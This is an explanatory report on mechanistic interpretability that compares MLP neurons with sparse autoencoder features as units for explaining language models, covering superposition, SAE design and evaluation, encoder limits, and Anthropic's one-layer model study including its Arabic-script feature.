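# Sparse Autoencoder Features and MLP Neurons as Units for Interpreting Language Models

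## Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder features are two kinds of unit into which researchers divide a language model's internal activity in order to explain it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training sets its internal numbers automatically, without anyone specifying what each one is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the resulting computation part by part. According to Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, the choice of parts matters because the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model, so nobody can search or list it unless it can be divided into parts that a person can understand separately. Neurons are already part of the model,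 while features come from a second network, the sparse autoencoder, which researchers train on the model's activity.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward or multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It may have hundreds of dimensions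 in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last block, a final step turns the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

An MLP layer first multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number in the longer vector. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second matrix maps the result back to the original length, and the layer adds it to the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector after the nonlinear step. Its input weights are the pattern it compares with the residual stream, and its output weights are the vector it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an account of a model that omits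 them is largely incomplete.

There is no good reason to study single coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is more reason to study single neurons in an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of the hidden vector separately, so a rotation would change what the layer computes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a privileged basis. This gives training some incentive to align concepts with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

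### Neurons that respond to several things

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Bricken and colleagues studied a very small language model with a single block and 512 neurons, and found one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Image classifiers have polysemantic neurons too. In InceptionV1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When a polysemantic neuron is active, we can infer only that one of several unrelated things is present, and an explanation that involves dozens of such neurons soon becomes unreadable.

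Researchers still disagree about how often individual neurons in language models can be tied to one concept. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the usual view that they very rarely can. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that some neuron-based accounts are readable, and they support this with experiments.

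### Superposition

Under the superposition hypothesis, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Most of these directions can't coincide with a neuron because there are too few neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

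Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, the directions that overlap with it look slightly active too. This does less harm when concepts are rare. If two concepts each appear on one token in a thousand, independently of each other, they appear together on one token in a million, so a network that lets them overlap almost never has to tell them apart while both are present. Interference does even less harm between concepts that exclude one another. Another neuron in the small model responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Bricken and colleagues remark that this makes sense because a passage is seldom in two languages at once.

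Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. One network took five artificial input variables, which represented concepts. Each variable was zero some fraction of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the five variables into two dimensions and then reconstructed them through a ReLU, and the loss gave more weight to errors on the more important variables. When the variables were almost always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each variable was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. A linear version, without the ReLU, never kept more variables than it had dimensions.

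Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a variable with the value 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on the two directions further away. The pentagon works because the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and a small negative offset can cancel the 0.31. But if both neighbours of an absent variable are active at once, the false readings add up to 0.62 and may get through, so the arrangement is useful only when this rarely happens.

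These are toy networks, and the paper calls it very unclear how far the results generalise to real ones. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) still treats interference between weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general and not just on one example.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons, even just one, were active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic because responding to several kinds of context can give a lower loss. For example, suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and sees four equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among three tokens for the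 others, at an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it turns on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, at a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The team then stopped trying to build a model with monosemantic neurons and worked on decomposing an ordinary model after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the input, and must make its copy with only a few hidden units active. Its structure is similar to that of an MLP layer. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record each token's activation vector at a chosen place in the model, and train the SAE on these vectors without labels. Bricken and colleagues recorded about 8 billion vectors of neuron activations from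 their model's MLP layer. Other studies record the residual stream or the output of an MLP layer.

For an activation vector x, the SAE produces an approximation x̂ of the form

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset. Each hidden unit i is a feature. Its activation fᵢ, which is zero or positive, comes from the encoder, the half of the SAE that compares x with a learned direction for each feature. The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which says what the feature contributes to the copy. Training minimises the average of

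‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, an L1 penalty that increases with each feature's activation and so pushes most features to zero on any given token. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE with no penalty could reproduce its input without separating anything. The SAE could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate, so Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each dᵢ at one.

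If the superposition hypothesis is right, sparsity makes it possible to recover thousands of feature activations from a few hundred numbers. Normally, infinitely many combinations of activations would fit those numbers, but recovery becomes feasible when almost all of the activations are zero. The loss doesn't reward features for making sense to a person, so whether they do has to be tested by experiment. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

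Three common variants differ mainly in how they determine which features are active. A ReLU SAE, the original kind, sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty above. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets everything below it to zero and leaves everything above it unchanged.

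The L1 penalty in the first design reduces how strongly features activate as well as how many activate, so the values of active features are too low. The two later designs address this problem. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in the Google DeepMind paper *Jumping Ahead* and found that they reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Human raters found features from the two about equally interpretable. DeepMind's later open collection for its Gemma 3 models, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, uses JumpReLU SAEs on every layer.

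### Measuring a dictionary

The full set of features in one SAE is its dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. The dictionaries that Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave to human raters had about 131,000 features and L0 values near 20, 75 and 150, so even in the densest, only about one feature in nine hundred was active on an average token.

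Reconstruction error is usually reported as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's squared error divided by that of a baseline that always outputs the average activation. It is zero for a perfect reconstruction and one for a reconstruction no better than the average. For a given width and training method, a lower L0 typically means a higher error, so a fair comparison between SAEs holds one of the two fixed. Good values on both don't prove that a dictionary's features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate feature for every possible vector, but nobody would learn anything from those features.

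In the replacement test, researchers run the model on some text, replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the later layers run on it, and measure how much the predictions change. They express the change as KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, or as the increase in the model's prediction loss. This catches a failure that squared error can miss, since a numerically small error may affect the part of the activation that later layers use.

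Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage of "loss recovered", where 100% is the intact model and 0% is the model with the activation set to zero. This percentage means little without its baseline. Setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, which makes SAEs look better than they are. The 16-million-feature dictionary scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

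An SAE's width can also overstate how many features it uses, because some features die. A dead feature never, or almost never, activates; Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. In their trials without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Bricken and colleagues used a cruder remedy. They paused training at intervals and redirected the dead features toward inputs that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

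### Three tests of a good unit

These numbers don't measure whether a unit helps anyone understand a model. Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for that. They wrote the conditions for features, but they apply equally to neurons, and this report uses them to assess the experiments in the following sections.

1. People can say when the unit is active, in a description that holds up on varied text, including examples written to break it.
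2. People can say what the unit changes downstream, and this fits the description of when it is active.
3. The units together explain a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the model's loss.

A unit can appear to meet the first condition without meeting it. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description of it as firing on every "stop" still received a high automated interpretation score, which measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity from a written description. The description covered the cases where the unit fired but was wrong about the many other uses of "stop" where it did not.

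To check the second condition, researchers can subtract a feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation, run the rest of the model and see which predictions get worse. This test matters especially for an SAE because its training doesn't use any information about what later layers do with the activations, so a feature might track a regularity in the text that the model doesn't use. That is less likely if removing the feature harms the predictions that its description suggests it should affect.

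Success on one condition doesn't imply success on another. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also stress that a feature may have an accurate description, or be useful for controlling a model, without being part of the computation the model normally performs.

Neurons have an advantage on the third condition. Together, the neurons of an MLP layer are its hidden vector, so their reconstruction error is zero. Their weakness is mostly on the first condition. An SAE gives up some exactness in return for units that people can describe. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much clearer the features are than neurons, and on how much of the layer's computation is left in the reconstruction error.

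## How an autoencoder resembles a feed-forward layer, and where the resemblance ends

An MLP layer and an SAE perform nearly the same arithmetic. Each compares an incoming vector with a set of learned directions, passes every comparison through a nonlinear function, and uses the results as weights in a sum of a second set of learned directions. For an MLP layer with n neurons and a ReLU, the output y for a residual stream vector x is

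y = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, cᵢ is an offset, aᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ holds its output weights. An SAE with m features, written the same way and with its own offsets, is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, where fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

and eᵢ is the encoder direction of feature i. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the MLP sum as a memory. In their terms kᵢ is a key, which the layer compares with the input, and vᵢ is the value that it retrieves when the two match. The parts of the two networks then pair off as follows.

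| MLP layer | SAE | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Key kᵢ | Encoder direction eᵢ | Determines which inputs activate the unit |
| Neuron activation aᵢ | Feature activation fᵢ | Measures how strongly the input matches |
| Value vᵢ | Decoder direction dᵢ | Determines what the unit adds to the output |

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) treat each feed-forward neuron as if it were an SAE feature, with the neuron's value vector as its decoder direction. They score the neurons on benchmarks that other researchers designed for SAEs.

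Geva and colleagues also tested whether the keys match recognisable patterns. They took a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, sampled ten neurons per layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of a neuron's passages and found at least one for every neuron, such as passages that end in "substitutes" or passages about television shows. To test the values, the team converted each one into a ranking of possible next tokens. From layer 11 upwards, the top token matched the real next token of the passage that activated the neuron most for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers, the two tokens almost never matched.

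This is better evidence for the keys than for the values, and it doesn't show that neurons are monosemantic. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A neuron's patterns can be related (one neuron's passages either ended in the word "press" or were about the news media), but the average doesn't show how often this is the case. We also can't infer much from a neuron's 25 strongest passages about the many passages that activate it weakly.

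### The argument for a simple encoder

Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for using SAEs: this resemblance, and the ability to process billions of activations. Finding a few directions that add up to a given vector is an old problem called sparse coding. Stronger algorithms exist for it, but they optimise separately for each vector, improving the answer over many steps, while an SAE's encoder gives its answer in a single pass.

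*Towards Monosemanticity* raises the concern that stronger dictionary learning algorithms might recover concepts from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest set of features that exactly reproduces an activation is NP-hard, so no known fast method always solves it, and a model's layers are certainly not solving it. An SAE's encoder has about the same power as an MLP layer, so if the encoder can extract a concept from an activation, the model plausibly can too.

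*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how large this difference in power could be. Suppose a model represents a million concepts, with 100 active at once. A step-by-step algorithm could recover them from about 920 dimensions, whereas a linear reading would need about 20,000. A typical transformer has around 4,096, enough for the algorithm but far too few for the linear reading. Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat this as a reason to use stronger algorithms. Bricken and colleagues' view suggests caution instead, because the linear maps at the start of every layer couldn't separate those concepts either.

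Hoagy Cunningham, who led another early SAE study, makes a related argument in *Some additional SAE thoughts*. Two very different scenes can produce almost the same photograph, so it may take elaborate inference to work out which one was photographed. If a network's activations were this ambiguous, its later layers would have trouble using them, because those layers read activations mostly through linear maps. The concepts the model uses should therefore be easy to read off, which gives a simple encoder a better chance of finding them.

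I find no flaw in this as a reason to prefer one kind of encoder, but it can't vouch for any single feature.

An encoder can have the same form as an MLP layer and still learn directions that no layer reads. The match was also only approximate in Bricken and colleagues' own model. That model has only one block, so no later MLP layer reads the hidden activations, and only linear maps and a rescaling lie between them and the predictions.

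### What differs

An MLP layer learns, along with every other layer, to improve the prediction of the next token, while an SAE learns to copy a vector. A transcoder falls in between, because it has the same shape but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In an SAE, a feature detects something in x and writes the same thing into the copy of x. A neuron's key and value need not match in this way, so a neuron may respond to one thing and add something quite different, and much of the layer's useful work consists of doing this.

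The training objective also affects how many meanings a unit takes on. Bricken and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is biased towards polysemantic units, while squared error, which the SAE minimises, need not be and sometimes favours monosemantic ones.

Ordinary language model training has no sparsity penalty. Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons (roughly 400 to 2,000) were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's whole output was not the top token for any single neuron. A list of active neurons is therefore long, and few of the neurons on it determine the layer's top token alone. When Ye and colleagues kept the ten most active neurons per token in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and dropped the rest, the shortened sum explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output.

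SAE and MLP activations are also on different scales. SAE training usually fixes every decoder direction at length one, so fᵢ is the size of the feature's contribution. Values in an MLP layer vary in length, so a weakly active neuron with a long value can contribute more than a strongly active one with a short value. Ye and colleagues corrected for this in one version of their comparison by multiplying each neuron's activation by the length of its value.

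Researchers choose the width of both networks, but they choose an SAE's width after the model exists and can train several SAEs on the same activations. If an SAE has 4,096 features and reconstructs 512-dimensional activations, its feature activations could change in at least 3,584 independent directions without changing the reconstruction, ignoring the rule that they can't be negative. The SAE therefore relies on sparsity to select one combination. An MLP layer has no such ambiguity, because its weights and input determine every neuron's activation.

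The SAE's placement also matters. Bricken and colleagues attached theirs to the hidden activations, where each feature is a combination of neurons and is easy to compare with them. But a typical MLP layer's hidden vector is four times as long as its output, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in which it can vary have no effect on the output. An SAE on the hidden activations must use some of its capacity to reconstruct variation that never reaches the rest of the model. The SAEs in Ye and colleagues' comparison avoid this by reconstructing the MLP output, but their features represent that output without showing what in the layer's input caused it.

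An SAE on the residual stream is trained on the combined output of all earlier layers, so we can't attribute its features to a single MLP layer. Cunningham also suggests that a model may build up a concept gradually over several layers. He trained a small stack of MLP layers to map pairs of inputs to outputs and found no single layer at which the answers appeared, though he doesn't regard this as decisive. If language models work similarly, a dictionary for a middle layer will contain features for partial results that may have no natural description.

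The model computes its neurons' activations whenever it runs. Researchers fit SAE features afterwards to a sample of activations, and the model would run identically if nobody had trained an SAE. A feature's activation is an estimate, while a neuron's activation can't be mistaken, even if the neuron is hard to describe, because it is the number the model uses.

### Why neurons have a privileged basis and MLP outputs do not

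Neurons have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. For example, if the values entering two neurons are (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for axes that are privileged in this way.

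In theory, the layer's output has no such axes, because it goes into the residual stream, which can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a 200-million-parameter model. They replaced its one axis-dependent operation, a normalisation step, with a version that treats all directions alike, then applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The prediction loss barely changed from about 3.02.

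Trained models nevertheless favour some coordinates of the residual stream. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 that sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors as the cause. They provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately, and a follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, concluded that Adam was the cause. The effect seems to be a by-product of training, because models trained with a random rotation between the stream and the layers performed just as well and had no extreme coordinates in the stream.

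SAE training does not depend on a privileged basis, even where one exists. If we rotated all the hidden activations before training, the encoder and decoder directions could rotate with them without changing the squared error or the sparsity penalty. A feature will line up with a neuron only if the pattern of activations happens to favour that direction. This helps if concepts are spread over many neurons, but it is a drawback if we want to know how the layer computed something, because the nonlinearity acted on each neuron separately.

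### A dictionary for two neurons

A small example shows two ways a feature can be misleading. It has two neurons, with activations x₁ and x₂, and an SAE with three features and no decoder offset.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| First-neuron feature | (1, 0) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
| Second-neuron feature | (0, 1) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) |
| Joint feature | (1, 1)/√2 | √2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) |

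Suppose both neurons have activation 3. The dictionary can reconstruct (3, 3) exactly by using the first-neuron and second-neuron features at 3 each, for an L1 penalty of 6, or the joint feature alone at 3√2, for a penalty of about 4.24. Mixtures of the three have penalties in between. The encoder gives the code with the smallest penalty, which has the joint feature on and the others off. Cunningham explains that, in general, the penalty for an exact reconstruction is lower when the active features point closer to the direction of the activation. Here the joint feature points exactly along (3, 3), while the other two are each 45 degrees away from it.

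The penalty favors the joint feature regardless of what caused the activation. The joint feature works well if one concept drives both neurons. But two unrelated concepts might each drive one neuron and happen to occur together, and then the code should use two separate features instead of merging them. The vector is (3, 3) in both cases, so the SAE can't distinguish them from this activation alone.

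*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* reported the same preference in trained SAEs. The artificial data had two groups of two variables, comparable to colours and shapes, and every example contained one variable from each group. A toy network compressed the four variables into two dimensions, and the SAEs trained on the result mostly learned colour-and-shape pairs instead of the separate variables. Commenters objected that this was hardly a failure, because nothing in the compressed data marked the original variables as the true ones, and the data varied most along the diagonals that the SAEs found. One of the researchers accepted this for the dataset in which paired variables always had equal strength. The objection is sound, but the problem for interpretation remains, because a dictionary reflects which combinations can be described compactly, and these need not be the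 parts that the model handles separately.

Now suppose the first neuron has activation 5 and the second has 0. The best code is the first-neuron feature at 5, which reconstructs (5, 0) exactly. The encoder turns that feature on at 5, but the joint feature also fires, because 5 + 0 − 3 = 2. It adds (2, 2), so the reconstruction is (7, 2). The dictionary can represent this input exactly, but the encoder misses the right code because it computes each feature's activation without accounting for what the other features already explain. A step-by-step algorithm could subtract the first feature's contribution, find nothing left over, and keep the joint feature off.

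In a language model's MLP layer, the same arithmetic wouldn't be an error, because the layer isn't supposed to copy anything. If it turned (5, 0) into (7, 2), later layers would use (7, 2).

Better encoder weights would not remove the problem. To copy every point (t, t) with the joint feature alone, the feature's activation must be √2 · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with w₁ + w₂ = 1 and no offset. At least one of the weights is then positive, so the joint feature also fires when only the corresponding neuron is active. This adds a positive amount to the inactive neuron's reconstructed value, and no other feature can cancel it because activations are never negative. An encoder that never activated the joint feature could copy everything exactly, but it would incur the higher penalty of 6 on (3, 3).

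*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code, even in cases where a stronger algorithm could. The result applies when there are more sources than dimensions and two or more sources can be active at once. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best one. Accepting this gap makes encoding faster, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also notes.

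O'Neill and colleagues then tried a stronger encoder on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one SAE with the usual encoder and one whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. Both had 16,896 features and were trained on the residual stream at layer 9. The stronger encoder gave a slightly lower reconstruction error with slightly fewer active features, but 22% of its features were dead, compared with 11% for the usual encoder. On 500 features from each SAE, the median automated interpretation score was 0.83 for the stronger encoder and about 0.6 for the usual one.

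O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretable features don't require a simple encoder. By contrast, Cunningham reports that his colleague Aidan Ewart tried a multilayer encoder, had trouble matching the ordinary SAE's performance and found the features less interpretable. The GPT-2 comparison deserves more weight because it has published numbers, although its authors say that the higher score needs investigation. But it doesn't settle Bricken and colleagues' concern, because a feature could score well while representing something that the model can't read. Only a test of the feature's effect on the model's predictions could rule this out.

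A stronger encoder also can't make up for a poor dictionary. In the two-neuron example the decoder directions were given, but in practice the SAE has to learn them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known directions, using combinations of concepts that had not appeared in training. When they kept the SAE's learned directions but replaced its encoder with a step-by-step algorithm, recovery remained poor because many of those directions were substantially wrong. With the true directions, the same algorithm recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

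### How a layer can compute a feature spread over many neurons

Features in an SAE trained on hidden activations often involve many neurons. Bricken and colleagues found one for Arabic script whose unit-length decoder direction has entries of magnitude at least 0.1 for 27 of the 512 neurons. Cunningham worried that this might mean the MLP layer does almost nothing nonlinear to such features, and that the real computation happens elsewhere. A linear map can't make anything linearly readable that wasn't already, so the layer's new computation has to come from the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately. A feature spread over many neurons changes each of them only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range.

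He later rejected this argument after working through a layer of 100 neurons with GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. He compared a direction along a single neuron, (1, 0, 0, …), with one spread evenly over all of them, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, …). Both have length one. For each direction, he took an input of size x along it, applied GELU to each neuron and measured the output along the same direction.

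For the single neuron, inputs of 1 and −1 give about 0.84 and −0.16, a clear bend. For the spread direction, each neuron receives only 0.1 or −0.1, and the totals are about 0.54 and −0.46, which is close to a straight line. The worry is justified at this input size. But if the input is ten times larger, each neuron again receives 1 or −1, and the totals are about 8.4 and −1.6, which is the single-neuron curve at ten times the scale. In general, a direction spread evenly over n neurons gives an output of √n · GELU(x/√n), so the input has to grow by a factor of √n to recover the full bend. Cunningham had implicitly assumed a factor of n. For 100 neurons the factor is 10 rather than 100, and he considers 10 feasible for a network.

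The signs of the entries also matter. If half are positive and half negative, the bends cancel, and the output along the direction is exactly x/2, a straight line at any scale. Input directions therefore need mostly positive or mostly negative entries to gain much from the nonlinearity. This leaves fewer useful directions, because most of the nearly perpendicular directions in a large space have a balance of signs.

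Larger inputs also interfere more with one another. Cunningham simulated layers with several active features and measured how much of the nonlinear bend in one feature's response remained. Spreading features over more neurons allowed a larger number of nearly perpendicular directions, but fewer features could be active together before interference hid the bend. His threshold for counting the bend as preserved was arbitrary, and he used random directions rather than a trained language model. The simulations show that a layer can compute sparse, distributed features with a nonlinearity that acts on one neuron at a time, but experiments on the layers of actual language models are needed to show whether they do.

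## The one-layer model: 512 neurons against 4,096 features

SAE features became the usual unit for interpreting language models after October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues compared them with the neurons of a trained MLP layer. They reported evidence that "there are better units of analysis than individual neurons". Part of the comparison used a method for describing units automatically that OpenAI researchers had published five months earlier.

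### Automatic descriptions of neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, these were the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some new passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant no relation.

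Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but said most of these were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could describe well, repeatedly adjusting each direction to raise its score. In layer 10, these directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Some improvement was guaranteed because the search optimised the score, but the size of the gap suggests that a layer contains directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons.

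A description can score highly and still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and half of the phrases they fired on did not fit. In one of their examples, a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Since a random passage almost never contains "2001", this scoring would usually miss the mistake.

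They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way the descriptions suggested. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another should change which year the model names next. They found little or no such effect. The descriptions may have been wrong, but the result would be the same if each concept were spread over many neurons, so that changing one made little difference.

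### Why the team gave up on sparse neurons

A model with monosemantic neurons would need no second network to interpret it, but Bricken and colleagues gave up trying to train one. In their one-neuron calculation, the loss is lower if the neuron marks two of four equally common contexts (about 0.69) than if it marks only one (about 0.82).

The difference comes from how much information an on/off signal can carry. Without the neuron, the model guesses among four tokens at a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. A neuron that is on a quarter of the time reduces this by 0.56, while one that is on half the time reduces it by 0.69, the most any on/off signal can achieve. The advantage of firing for many contexts is larger when each context is rare. With a thousand equally common contexts, a neuron that fired for only one would lower the loss by less than 0.01, while a neuron that fired for 500 would still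 lower it by 0.69.

This argument depends on neurons being scarce. With four neurons for the four contexts, each neuron could mark one context and the loss would be zero. A language model deals with far more concepts than any ordinary layer has neurons, so scarcity is a reasonable assumption, but a much wider layer would weaken the argument. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), a later and more successful attempt, trained a small model with a wide layer of sparse neurons and found them highly interpretable.

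Changing the activation function had not solved the problem either. Bricken and colleagues report that SoLU, which Anthropic designed to align concepts with neurons, may have made some neurons clearer while making others less clear.

### The model and its dictionaries

The model had a residual stream of 128 dimensions and a single MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes web pages, code and scientific papers. Dictionaries for such a small model take little compute to train, and each feature's effect on the model's scores for possible next tokens is easy to calculate because it is nearly linear. The team acknowledges that the model's simplicity also makes the results less certain to hold in deeper models.

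To train the SAEs, the team recorded activations on 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, which gave 10 billion vectors. They trained on about 8 billion of these, without repeating any, and found that more data made the features look sharper. Their dictionaries ranged from one feature per neuron to 256, and they concentrated on one with 4,096 features (eight per neuron), labelled A/1. Of these features, 168 never activated on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. The team excluded both groups from later analyses, leaving 3,636 features.

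The researchers had no single metric for judging whether a dictionary was good. A measure based on total information didn't match their judgement of which features made sense, so they inspected features by hand and also tracked the reconstruction error and how often features fired.

### Following the Arabic-script feature

One feature in A/1 responds to Arabic script, which Arabic, Persian and Urdu use. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because a computer can recognise the script from its characters, so they could check independently when the feature should fire.

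The first test measured the Arabic script feature's specificity, meaning how often the script is present when the feature is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when the activation is above 5. The weak activations on other text could mean that the feature's direction is slightly wrong, or that some polysemanticity remains. They matter less than the strong ones, because a feature's effect on the predictions increases with its activation, and most of this feature's total activation comes from Arabic text.

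The feature does less well on sensitivity, which is how often it is active when the script is present. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but a different Arabic feature fired on all five. When the tokeniser splits a character into two tokens, this feature typically responds only to the second, and another feature responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the independent check was 0.74. Because several features respond to Arabic script, an accurate description of this one would have to be narrower than "Arabic script". Wider dictionaries often divide concepts further, an effect known as feature splitting.

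To see how the feature affects the output, the team multiplied its decoder direction by the weights that lead to the next-token predictions. The result was close to zero for most tokens but high for a small, separate group, mainly Arabic characters and the fragments that form them. The team then removed the feature's contribution while the model processed real text. In one passage, this made every Arabic token less likely and a full stop more likely. When they instead held the feature at its highest observed activation while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, the generated text changed in line with the feature's description. These results are good evidence that the model uses the direction.

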